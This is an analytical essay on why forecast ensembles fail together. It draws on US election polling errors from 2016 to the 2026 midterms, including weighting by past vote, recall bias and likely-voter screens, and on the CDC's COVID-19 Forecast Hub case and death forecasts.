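The example also explains why the task force couldn't identify the cause from its reweighted polls. To make this poll show a tie, an analyst would have to raise the Republican share from 50% to 52.4%, as if the poll had too few Republicans, even though its weighted sample had the right number. In Pennsylvania, the task force had to raise the Republican share from 37% to 39% and cut the Democratic share from 40% to 38%. This could mean that the poll had too few Republicans, unrepresentative Republicans or both.

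The figures on past vote are more suggestive. Under a Wisconsin poll's original weights, Trump led by 3 points in respondents' reported 2016 votes, compared with his actual margin of about 1 point in the state. Matching the 2020 result required raising that lead to 12 points. Either the poll's 2016 Trump voters were unusually friendly to Biden, or Trump's 2016 voters turned out at a higher rate than Clinton's, which would make the 2016 result the wrong target for weighting.

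Errors in polling people who had not voted in 2016 could also account for much of the overall miss. In one set of Michigan interviews, these people favoured Biden by 39 points, while a crude estimate from the change in vote totals suggests his lead among them was 18 points. The task force calculated that a 20-point error among 30% of voters would shift the overall margin by 6 points, which is more than the average polling error.

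Later evidence suggests that nonresponse within groups is a lasting problem. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026; Harper Wang, not the Princeton forecaster) uses the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 people per election that uses official records to confirm who voted. In 2020, the odds that a Republican voter appeared in the sample were about 0.6 times those for a Democratic voter, a larger gap than in the example above. The survey's own weights corrected about 62% of the imbalance.

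Metrick and Wang then estimated a correction from the 2020 results in each congressional district and applied it unchanged to 2024. The corrected 95% ranges contained the result in 98.2% of districts, indicating that much of the bias had carried over. The correction still left an average shift of 1.7 points in vote share, or 3.4 on the margin, enough to change the winner of a close race. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar problem in the 2024 survey. Even among respondents with a confirmed vote, state estimates of Trump's share had a typical error of 12 points, compared with 7 for Kamala Harris.

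### How the right winner hid a larger miss

All 66 late national polls had Biden ahead, and he won. Fortune (2020) calculated that FiveThirtyEight's forecasts missed the margin in 14 battleground states by 4.1 points on average, up from 3.4 in 2016. But they had the wrong winner in only two of those states, compared with five in 2016. Fortune suggested that Biden's victory had softened the backlash against pollsters.

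Biden won despite a larger polling error than Clinton's because his lead in the polls was larger. The 2016 national polls had Clinton ahead by about 3.4 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.1, an error of 1.3. Had they overstated her lead by 3.9 points, as the 2020 polls did Biden's, she would have lost the popular vote as well as the presidency. Biden's win by 306 electoral votes to 232 was also closer than it looked, because fewer than 50,000 votes in three states decided it. Sam Wang, whose Princeton model had rated a Clinton win nearly certain in 2016, projected 342 electoral votes for Biden, according to Scientific American.

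Counting correct winners is therefore a misleading measure of an ensemble's accuracy. If the polls all overestimate the leader's margin by 4 points, the count doesn't change where the polled lead is 8 points, but the forecast winner loses wherever it is 3.

### The Economist's 97%

Forecasters had changed their models after 2016 to allow for more shared error. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris built one of these models for the Economist and describe it in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (2020). The model, which extends an earlier one by Drew Linzer, starts with a prediction based on the economy, presidential approval and past results, lets opinion drift at random from day to day, and updates on state and national polls. It also corrects for differences between pollsters, including whether they adjust for party.

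The main safeguard was a table of correlations between states. The modellers based it on how similar states were in past votes and in traits such as education, then set negative correlations to zero and added a constant so that all states moved together more. They also applied a scaled version of the table to the polling errors.

On the eve of the election, the model gave Biden a 97% chance of winning. Its 95% ranges for him were 259 to 415 electoral votes and 51.5% to 57.3% of the two-party vote. The vote range implies a typical error of about 1.5 points in vote share, or 3 on the margin, compared with a scale of about 0.5 in Princeton's 2016 forecast. Biden won about 52.3% of the two-party vote, near the bottom of the range. If the forecast followed a bell curve, the chance of a share that low or lower was about 8%.

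The forecast gave Biden such a high chance because his predicted lead was nearly 9 points. On the same assumption, a 97% chance means he needed roughly 51.6% of the vote to win the Electoral College. Doubling the typical error would have lowered his chance only to about 83% and left the central prediction about 2 points too high. A few days after the vote, Gelman and Morris (2020) conceded in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* that their error term had only widened the ranges, when ideally they would have corrected the bias itself.

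Subtracting the 2016 state polling error of 3 points from Biden's lead would have improved the 2020 forecast, cutting his predicted share to 52.9% and his chance of winning to about 81%. But the same rule would have made the 2016 forecast worse. State polls had understated Barack Obama's margin by 2.3 points in 2012, so correcting for that error would have given Clinton an even larger lead.

Most states fell inside the model's 95% ranges, but Gelman and Morris attributed this to luck. A slightly better result for Biden would have put all 50 states inside, and a slightly worse one would have put many of them outside together. They also found that, excluding Illinois and Hawaii, adding 2 points to Clinton's 2016 share in every state would have predicted the result about as well as all their poll analysis. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody knew beforehand that 2 points was the right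 amount to add.

Gelman (2021) wrote in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* that the model had allowed for a shared error of roughly 3 points of vote share in either direction. The actual national error of 2 points was within that allowance but at the high end of what the modellers had expected. He wished the modellers had also shown how the forecast depended on the size of the polling error. By the rough calculation above, such a graph would have shown Biden winning if the polls overstated his share by 2 points and in serious trouble at 3. Readers could then have judged how likely a 3-point error was.

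In *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), Gelman judged that the model had performed reasonably well "with some hiccups". That seems fair for the ranges, but Biden's win is weak evidence for the 97% forecast, because a forecast of 80% would also have favoured him. Betting markets had put his chance at 60% to 70%, although Gelman attributes part of the difference to hopeful bettors in a sluggish market.

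### After the repair

Several causes contribute to the error that polls share, including samples with too many college graduates, late swings, and partisans who won't talk to pollsters. Weighting by education addresses the first but doesn't measure the others. The 2020 polls might well have been worse without it, but forecasters couldn't safely reduce their allowance for shared error just because pollsters had corrected one cause of the 2016 miss.

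Polls of the 2018 Senate and governor's races had an average signed error of only 0.1 points, so a forecaster in early 2020 could reasonably have concluded that the polling problem was over. Clinton and colleagues thought the voters missing from polls might turn out only in presidential years or only for Trump, or the pandemic might have changed who answered. They warned that if these voters turned out only in presidential years, accurate polls in 2022 would be weak evidence that the 2024 polls would be accurate.

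In July 2020 Heidemanns and colleagues wrote that, for modelling voters' intentions, the election was "not fundamentally different" from those they had used to calibrate their model. It is still hard to say whether they were wrong. Before 2016 the signed error of state polls was typically about 1.5 points. If nothing had changed, two successive errors together as large as those of 2016 and 2020 (3.0 and 4.3 points) would have a chance of about one in 15, allowing for the small number of earlier elections, and about one in 30 if they also had to be in the same direction. National polls missed by 6.0 points in 1980, so a miss this large was not new. *Bias and excess variance in election polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2024) separates polling error from real changes in opinion and estimates that state polls overstated Democrats by about 2 points of vote share in both 2016 and 2020, which looks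 more like one persistent bias than a new failure each time.

People who combine polls should base their allowance for shared error on all past polling misses, including those whose causes pollsters have since fixed. Giving extra weight to the pollsters who did best in 2020 would be risky. The task force warned that a firm could have looked accurate that year simply by adding Republicans to its sample without good reason, and such a firm would overstate Republican support once the shared error shrank.

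## The 2026 midterm polls

After 2020, pollsters did not know exactly why their samples had too few Trump supporters, but they could still correct for the shortage. They usually weight by party or by how respondents say they voted in the last presidential election. Kennedy (2026), in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*, reports that almost 70% of national polls did this in 2024, and that it has made polls modestly more accurate. But polls understated support for Democrats in the November 2026 midterms, after overstating it in the three previous presidential elections.

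### Weighting by past vote

A pollster who weights by past vote asks respondents whom they voted for in 2024 and weights the sample so that the answers match the result, a 1.5-point win for Trump over Kamala Harris. Many pollsters combine this with other targets. For its December 2025 survey *Party Handling of Issues*, YouGov weighted by 2024 vote, 2020 vote and turnout, party identification, voter registration and demographics.

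According to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, weighting by past vote generally works better when polls underrepresent the same kind of people each time. Before 2016 the pattern varied from one election to the next, but since then polls have underrepresented Republicans. Pew added 2024 vote to its weighting in June 2025. Because it already weighted by party, the change moved 182 of 184 estimates by a point or less. Pew cautioned that the method might not work indefinitely.

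The method depends on people reporting their past vote correctly. Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting's *Total Recall Bias*, a study by the polling group State Navigate, cites research from the Netherlands, Canada, France and Norway that compared people's recalled votes with their earlier reports. Recall drifts toward the party people support now, mostly among the least engaged voters. Pew reduces the problem by asking its panel members how they voted soon after each election, but a pollster who interviews people for the first time two years later can't do this.

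A made-up example shows how this can bias a poll. Of 1,100 people who will vote in 2026, 490 voted for Harris in 2024, 510 voted for Trump and 100 stayed home. Democrats now have the support of 480 Harris voters, 60 Trump voters and 60 people who stayed home, so they lead by 600 to 500, or 9 points. But 20 of the 60 Trump voters who switched tell the pollster they didn't vote in 2024.

| Reported 2024 vote | Respondents | Target | Weight | Weighted Democrats | Weighted Republicans |
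|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 490 | 490 | 1.00 | 480 | 10 |
| Trump | 490 | 510 | 1.04 | 42 | 468 |
| Did not vote | 120 | 100 | 0.83 | 67 | 33 |

The weighted poll has Democrats ahead by 7 points, which understates their lead by 2 points even though only 4% of Trump's voters misreported their vote. Trump voters who still report voting for him are more loyal than Trump voters as a whole, and the weighting makes them count for more. The 20 people who no longer report it are grouped with the non-voters, who count for less. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimate that recall bias makes a standard national poll understate Democrats by about 2 points, or by 1 point on a more conservative estimate from a single polling firm's data.

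### Predicting who will vote

Pollsters also have to guess which respondents will vote. In the simplest likely-voter model, pollsters ask respondents how likely they are to vote and drop everyone below some cutoff. For more elaborate models, they look up each respondent in the voter file, the official record of who voted in past elections, and combine that history with traits such as age to estimate the respondent's probability of voting. A respondent with a 40% chance then counts as 0.4 of a voter.

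Vote history had done well in validation. Pew Research Center (2016) interviewed 2,424 registered voters before and after the 2014 midterms and matched them to the voter file. Counting everyone who was registered, or everyone who intended to vote, meant counting far too many people who stayed home. Nearly all the methods improved when they included vote history. In 2024, models that used voter files or several variables again had lower errors than those that relied on people's own predictions.

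A turnout model built on vote history gives a low probability of voting to anyone who rarely votes. This causes little error if these people mostly stay home or split evenly between the parties. If they turn out in large numbers for one party, every poll that uses such a model will understate that party's support.

### The 2024 polls

*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues for AAPOR, analysed 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. The polls missed the margin by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016, and state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. Overall, the polls still overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points. National presidential polls missed by an average of 2.6 points ignoring direction, and by 2.5 points when errors in opposite directions cancel out, so nearly all of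 them erred in the same direction.

Past-vote weighting seems to have helped. When the task force reweighted the raw interviews that pollsters had shared, samples weighted only by demographics overstated Democrats by more than 5 points on average. Also weighting by 2020 vote reduced this error to 3.4 points.

Matching samples to a past election result also brought the polls closer together. Late polls of the same battleground state scattered by 2.3 points on the margin, compared with 3.3 in 2020. Simple random samples of 800 voters would scatter by about 3.5 points from chance alone. Pasek and colleagues attributed the agreement to shared methods, not herding. When pollsters all match their samples to the same past result, much of the random variation disappears, but any error in that target affects every poll.

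Pasek and colleagues warned that weighting to past vote can "hard-code" the old electorate into a poll, and that similar turnout assumptions can amplify shared blind spots. This had already happened on a small scale in 2024, when most pollsters assumed an electorate like that of 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden.

### How large the 2026 miss was

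Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026. Using results as of 24 November, Stevenson (2026) reports in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* that Democrats won a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and all six races that the Cook Political Report had called toss-ups.

In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, G. Elliott Morris (2026), who helped build the Economist's 2020 model and now runs the newsletter Strength In Numbers, compared the results with polls from the final three weeks. He found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. They beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. National polls had them ahead by about 9 points in the House vote, and in mid-November they were on track to win that vote by about 14.

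Some of the state errors were much larger. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compared early counts with RealClearPolling's averages. In Texas, James Talarico led the average by 2.6 points and won a Senate seat by 12.1. In Georgia, Jon Ossoff led by 8.6 and won by about 18. The averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

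Commentators disagreed about how bad the polling miss was, largely because they measured different things. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, an Axios article from the day after the election, compared an early estimate of a 13-point House win with Silver Bulletin's final average of 8.9. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, judged the polls less harshly, concluding that they had captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

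| Analysis | What it measured | Verdict on 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rothschild | National House vote against one polling average | Miss of about 4 points, larger than 2016 and 2024 and similar to 2020 |
| Morris | House vote and individual races, against polls from the last three weeks | Average miss of 3.5 points, fourth since 1998 behind 2020, 1998 and 2016 |
| Keeter | House vote and 27 Senate and governor's races, against three sets of averages | Right direction, Democratic advantage too small |

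These verdicts are compatible. In 2016 the national presidential polls were good, with a signed error of 1.0 point in Pasek and colleagues' recalculated figures, but the state polls were poor, with a signed error of 3.3 points. In 2026 the national House polls missed by about 5 points, while polls of individual Senate, House and governor's races missed by a little over 3. National House polls alone make 2026 look worse than 2016, but Morris's average over many races shows a slightly smaller error in 2026. Rothschild's headline compares one national contest with averages over several kinds of race in presidential years, and he calls such comparisons imperfect in the article.

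Keeter's verdict is true, but getting the winners right was an easier test, as it was in 2020, because Democrats were ahead in most of the important races. An error of the same size in the other direction would have badly damaged the polls' reputation. In 2024, counting winners made the polls look worse than they were. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* found the lowest average error in its records, which start in 1998, but also the lowest share of polls with the right winner.

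The size of the miss was ordinary by Morris's measure. If errors follow a bell curve with a typical miss of 2.8 points, about a third of elections should have a miss of 3.5 points or more. The change of direction surprised people more. Morris counts 2026 as the first time since 2012 that the polls underestimated Democrats overall, though AAPOR's figures show that they also did so by 0.6 points in 2022.

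### Wrong samples or wrong turnout

Morris argues that pollsters reached the right people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote. The evidence comes mostly from the Strength In Numbers poll, which weights all adults to the 2024 result. Respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. The people who voted in 2026 had backed Harris by about 5 points, according to the Voter Poll, a survey of the electorate published by CNN. The definite voters favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the projected margin of 14.

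Morris also checked whether the final poll had missed Trump voters who had changed sides. In that poll, 9% of the Trump voters who were certain to vote backed Democrats, compared with 7% in the Voter Poll. Harris's voters split 97% to 2% in both. People who hadn't voted in 2024 favoured Democrats by 70% to 22% in the final poll and 71% to 25% in the Voter Poll.

This is good evidence against a simple shortage of Democrats in the samples. Keeter also reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys, which on its own would have pushed the polls toward Democrats. But Morris's comparison can't rule out recall bias, because the Voter Poll also relies on recalled votes. A former Trump voter who falsely reports staying home in 2024 would be in the wrong group in both surveys.

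The over-correction argument is that weighting to the 2024 vote made the samples too Republican for a midterm. In the Voter Poll, Harris's voters backed Democrats by 95 points and Trump's backed Republicans by 84. Replacing Harris voters with Trump voters in 1% of the electorate would therefore cut the Democratic lead by about 1.8 points and shift the recalled 2024 margin by 2 points. After allowing for the roughly one voter in ten who skipped 2024 (the share needed for these figures to produce a 14-point Democratic win), each point of error in the recalled margin changes the Democratic lead by about 0.8 points.

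Nuttycombe and colleagues found that in polls from September onwards, respondents' recalled 2024 vote was on average 2.2 points more Democratic than the actual result, or roughly Harris +0.7 nationally. The real electorate was about Harris +5. That 4.3-point gap would have lowered the Democratic lead in the polls by about 3.4 points, around two-thirds of the national House miss. This calculation is crude because the average includes state polls and probably some polls of all registered voters, which aren't meant to match the final electorate.

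Either of two mistakes could produce the same gap. A pollster can weight likely voters directly to the 2024 result, which forces the midterm electorate to look like the presidential one, or weight all adults correctly and then drop too many Democrats who rarely vote. Morris's poll shows that past-vote weighting doesn't have to cause a miss if the pollster applies it to all adults and lets the electorate differ from them. That is probably why Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, blame likely-voter screens and still defend weighting by past vote.

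Morris has a stake in this because the Strength In Numbers poll uses the method. Its final figure had Democrats ahead by only 12 points. It is also easier to pick out the "definitely" voters after the election than before it. Pew's 2014 test had shown that relying on people's own predictions of whether they will vote counts too many who don't, so a careful pollster had good reason to prefer vote history in 2026.

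Differences between pollsters give some support to both explanations. In Stevenson's comparison of final polls in the toss-up Senate races, YouGov understated the Democrat in all five races it covered, by 4 points on average. AtlasIntel overstated the Democrat in four of six, and its errors almost cancelled out. The New York Times/Siena poll came closest, with an average miss of 2.1 points. It had declined to weight by recalled vote in 2024, as a reader of Silver Bulletin noted, and did relatively poorly that year. If it kept to that policy, its accuracy in 2026 is consistent with over-correction, but six races are too few to separate the effect of weighting from that of a pollster's other choices.

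A late swing is a less convincing explanation. Two weeks before the vote, the economist Robert Frank argued in *Why Current Polling Averages May, in Fact, Understate Democratic Support* (Talking Points Memo) that undecided voters would break toward Democrats because almost everyone around them disapproved of Trump. If 8% were undecided and split 6–2 instead of evenly, the Democratic margin would grow by 4 points. But Morris's definite voters already favoured Democrats by 15.2 points in September and October, which leaves little room for a swing.

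### Whether the warnings were usable

Polls underestimated Democrats in the governor's elections of November 2025, a year before the midterms. *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (Draeger, 2025) found that the New Jersey Democrat led the polling average by 3.3 points and won by 13, while the Virginia Democrat led by 10.2 and won by 15.2. Draeger mainly blamed the late effects of a government shutdown, but also warned that samples that worked in 2024 would not work in the midterms. In an interview published as Krugman's *After the Dem Sweep*, Morris said that pollsters who weighted by recalled vote had underestimated Democrats by more than other pollsters had.

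In July, Morris (2026) reported in *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* that the likeliest voters were more Democratic than the wider public, reversing the usual pattern of the previous five cycles. On 15 September, Morris argued that recall bias was making polls understate Democrats by about a point. Shortly before the election, Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated the understatement at 1 to 2 points. These warnings weren't independent, because Morris sat on State Navigate's polling committee and both analyses used interviews by the firm Verasight.

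There were also warnings in the opposite direction. In August the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini showed that summer Senate polls had overstated Democrats by about 6 points over four cycles, including 2020 and 2024, when the polls leaned heavily toward Democrats (Morris, 2026). On 8 October the Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026), reported that polls had favoured one party or the other by an average of 2 points over 14 election cycles, but by less than a point in 2018 and 2022. The Post also warned that month, in an analysis summarised by Rothschild, that polls calibrated to 2024 could underestimate Democrats if turnout among Trump voters collapsed.

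Other experts were unsure which way the polls might miss. The analyst Sean Trende, quoted in Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026), could think of reasons for a miss either way, including over-correction and too much weight on 2024 turnout. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, which Pew republished on 29 October, warned that turnout is hard to predict, especially in midterms, and that fake respondents were getting into online polls. Such a warning is a reason to widen a forecast's range, but not to move its midpoint in either direction.

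Taken at face value, Ruffini's figure would have cut the Democrats' 9-point lead in the national House polls to 3, while the recall-bias estimates would have raised it to 10 or 11. The Democrats won by about 14. The warnings that polls understated Democrats were right about the direction of the error but greatly underestimated its size. Morris, who had made that case in September, admitted afterwards to not expecting to be "quite this right."

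Still, forecasters had better reason to move the forecast toward Democrats than toward Republicans. Ruffini's argument extended a pattern of past polling errors, the largest of which came in presidential years. The argument for moving toward Democrats rested on a known mechanism, and polls in 2025 had already failed in the way it predicted. Forecasters could also check it, because about half of the polls in September and October published their respondents' recalled vote.

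They would have needed a benchmark for that number, and even the people looking at it were probably too cautious. Nuttycombe and colleagues expected a midterm electorate to be a couple of points more Democratic than the 2024 result, which was about what the average poll already showed. Virginia was a better guide, because its 2025 voters had backed Harris by roughly six points more than the state did in 2024, and the 2026 electorate turned out to be about 6.5 points more Democratic than the national 2024 result. Applying Virginia's shift to the national polls, with the same 0.8 conversion, would have raised the Democrats' lead from 9 points to about 12. But it would also have meant trusting one state's off-year election over likely-voter models that had passed their tests in 2014 and 2024.

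## The COVID-19 forecast ensembles

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemic forecasters learned within weeks whether a change in their methods had worked, because new counts of cases and deaths kept coming in, while pollsters who change their methods after a miss wait two or four years. In the United States, the forecasters' ensemble became the official forecast. Its average record was very good, but it was badly wrong about case numbers in each of the three large waves between late 2020 and early 2022.

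### How the Hub combined forecasts

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a research lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. University groups, companies, government agencies and individuals could submit forecasts, using any method and data. By May 2022 the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The teams forecast newly reported deaths, cases and hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead, for each state and the whole country.

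Each forecast was a set of quantiles. If a model's 97.5% quantile for next week's deaths in Ohio is 400, the model gives a 97.5% chance that deaths will be 400 or fewer. The range from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile is the 95% interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The Hub combined the forecasts one quantile at a time, so the ensemble's 97.5% quantile was calculated only from the members' 97.5% quantiles.

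The Hub took the mean of its members' forecasts until July 2020, when it switched to the median. If five models put the 97.5% quantile at 90, 100, 110, 120 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,084 and the median is 110. Members did submit forecasts this extreme, because of software errors, wrong assumptions or odd data. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes a week in February 2021 when Ohio's data contained a large spike in reported deaths and two models' forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. The mean and the median usually scored about the same, but the mean occasionally failed badly. A similar hub for 32 European countries also switched from the mean to the median, in July 2021 (*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*).

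The Hub's researchers scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, where lower is better. A single interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the size of the miss, where α is the probability the interval leaves out. If a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30, the score is 20 + (2/0.5) × 10 = 60. The full score is a weighted combination of the forecast's interval scores and the error of its median.

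The researchers then compared each model with a naive baseline, which assumes that next week's count will equal this week's and bases its uncertainty range on past weekly changes. A relative score below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

### Deaths

The ensemble did best on deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had the best relative score, 0.61, just ahead of two individual models at 0.63 and 0.64. Nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals 53% of the time.

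These averages cover quiet weeks as well as waves. Cramer and colleagues separately examined selected states during four waves and found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some of those waves, such as North Dakota's and Florida's, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

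### Cases

Case forecasts were much less reliable than death forecasts, though potentially more useful because people test positive well before they die. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. Of about two dozen models, only 7 beat the baseline for states and 11 for the whole country.

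The ensemble was one of them, and it beat the baseline on average in every phase of the epidemic. But its intervals were far too narrow when cases were changing quickly. The share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020 the share fell below 50% even for forecasts one week ahead.

The baseline, which never predicts any change, did surprisingly well. Lopez and colleagues found that it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, but only because its forecast range was wider. Many models also got the direction wrong. They most often predicted an increase when cases were at their peak.

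LNQ-ens1 was the only model that clearly outperformed the ensemble at forecasting cases. It combined three machine-learning models, which its team reweighted by hand every week. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome at least 90% of the time for states, counties and the whole country. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model's record doesn't cover the Delta or Omicron waves.

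### The forecast of January 2021

In mid-January 2021 the United States recorded close to 1.8 million new cases a week, according to Xinhua's *US sees drop in COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations, deaths* (2021). CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) combined the forecasts of 33 groups and predicted 1.3 to 2.4 million cases for the week ending 6 February. The midpoint is 1.85 million, so the ensemble in effect predicted little change.

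Cases fell instead. Reuters' *U.S. COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations log biggest weekly drops since pandemic started* (2021) reported about 825,000 cases in the week ending 7 February, 37% below the bottom of the forecast range. Reuters made its own count and ended its week a day later, but neither difference could explain a gap that large.

The scoring rule heavily penalizes false precision. For a 95% interval (α = 0.05), it adds 40 to the score for each case between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The interval's width contributes 1.1 million and the miss 40 × 475,000 = 19 million, for a total of about 20 million. A forecast of 0.8 to 2.8 million, also centred close to the January level, would have scored 2 million.

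The death forecast from the same week was much more accurate. The CDC ensemble predicted 16,200 to 29,600 deaths for the week ending 6 February, and Reuters counted 22,751 the week before, near the middle of that range. On 10 February the CDC published a new forecast of 355,000 to 869,000 cases for the week ending 6 March. By then the ensemble was predicting a decline, but cases had already been falling for four weeks.

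### Why the members failed together

The January forecast combined 33 models from separate teams. According to the CDC's list, 28 of the teams assumed that existing social distancing would continue for the next four weeks, four assumed that it would change, and one combined both kinds of model. The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in the epidemic, but Cramer and colleagues note that most models' forecasts depended on particular assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus. If nearly all members assume that nothing will change, the ensemble's range leaves out most of the uncertainty about whether it will.

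The teams also relied heavily on the same data. The Hub scored forecasts against counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University and, for deaths, encouraged teams to train their models on those counts. Death forecasters could use reported cases as an early signal, but case forecasters had no comparable signal. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys helped a little. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) found that these signals helped most when cases were stable and often stopped helping when cases were rising fast.

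Without an early signal, many models extended the recent trend, which is reasonable in most weeks. But epidemics grow and shrink by a percentage each week, so errors at a turning point compound. Suppose a state has 100,000 cases this week, and cases have been growing by 30% a week. Extending the trend gives 130,000 cases next week and 286,000 in four weeks. If cases instead start to fall by 15% a week, there will be 85,000 next week and 52,000 in four weeks. The forecast is 1.5 times the actual number after one week and 5.5 times after four. Every model that extends the trend errs in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't cancel the errors.

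New variants caused the opposite error, because forecasts based on the recent trend were too low when a variant took off. Ray and colleagues report that in July 2021 only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. Its team was using current data on which variants were circulating. The median of several dozen forecasts hardly moves when one differs from the rest. This protected the ensemble from software errors, but it also meant that the one correct forecast had little effect. At the time, the Hub could not easily have told a correct outlier from a software error. Ray and colleagues warn that screening out extreme forecasts could remove the few that correctly predict exponential growth.

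### When the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

Reich and colleagues reviewed the ensemble's record in September 2021, as the Delta wave was ending. One week ahead, the 95% intervals had contained 89% to 92% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Four weeks ahead, the figure was 88% for deaths but below 80% for cases, and the failures came in runs of consecutive weeks. They settled on an informal rule that a forecast was too unreliable to publish if its 95% intervals contained less than half the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. They admitted they had chosen this rule after looking at the results. On 6 September the Hub cut its official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two, and on 27 September to one. It also limited hospital forecasts to 14 days.

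When Omicron spread, the one-week forecasts failed too. In mid-December the CDC's ensemble predicted between 620,000 and 1.3 million cases for the week up to Christmas (*CDC predicts up to 1.3 million new COVID cases by Christmas*, from the television station WHEC). On 27 December the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) predicted 1.06 to 2.03 million for the following week. The seven-day average later peaked at 806,000 cases a day, or 5.6 million a week, according to Metaculus' *What will be the maximum 7 day weekly average of COVID cases* (2021), a question on a forecasting website. The last case forecasts the CDC posted, in December, had the worst scores on record, and in most places the outcome fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

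The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month. A notice from the US health department the next month, HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), explained that too many outcomes had fallen outside the forecast intervals. The CDC would keep collecting case forecasts but would not summarise them until their performance had improved for a sustained period. It kept publishing death forecasts until 13 March 2023, when CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023) still warned readers not to rely on them for the timing of rapid changes.

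### What weekly outcomes can and cannot teach

Even with weekly outcomes, the Hub's rule takes weeks to detect a failure. If one-week forecasts start to fail, the fourth failure in a row is visible four weeks after the first bad forecast. For four-week forecasts it takes seven weeks, because each outcome arrives four weeks after the forecast. That is much faster than with elections, but it is a long time in an epidemic wave. If the forecasts start to fail while cases are rising, cases may be close to their peak by the time the rule detects the failure.

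Weekly data contain less information than their volume suggests, as do thousands of polls from a handful of elections. The 556,050 predictions of deaths that Cramer and colleagues evaluated covered only about four national waves.

Reich and colleagues therefore wanted to see good forecasts during both the rise and the fall of another wave before restoring the longer horizons. They noted that forecasts three or four weeks ahead could look accurate for many months and then fail for a sustained period. But judging models only on turning points would reward a model that always predicts a dramatic change.

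### Trained weights against a plain median

Since some models had much better records than others, the Hub could have given them more weight. An ensemble that sets weights from past performance is a trained ensemble, while one that treats all members equally is untrained. Ray and colleagues tested both, using this formula for the weight of model m:

weight of m = exp(−θ × Sₘ) / sum of exp(−θ × S) over all models

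S is a model's relative score over the previous 12 weeks, and θ controls how strongly the weights favour models with lower, better scores. If θ is 0, all models count equally. With θ = 5 and three models scoring 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the 12-week window and kept only the ten best models.

Between July 2020 and April 2021, the trained ensembles beat the untrained ones for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then finalized their methods on 3 May 2021 and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. The trained ensembles were still better for deaths, so the Hub adopted one for its official death forecasts in November 2021. The trained ensembles were worse than the plain median for cases.

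One reason was that the pool of models had changed. The trained ensemble had relied on LNQ-ens1 for cases, and when that model left in June 2021, it shifted the weight to Karlen-pypm. Karlen-pypm had by far the best scores at the start of the Delta wave, but it kept predicting growth as the wave receded and had the worst scores a few weeks later. The ensemble increased Karlen-pypm's weight just as the model's performance dropped. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, one of the few models that had predicted the rise of Omicron.

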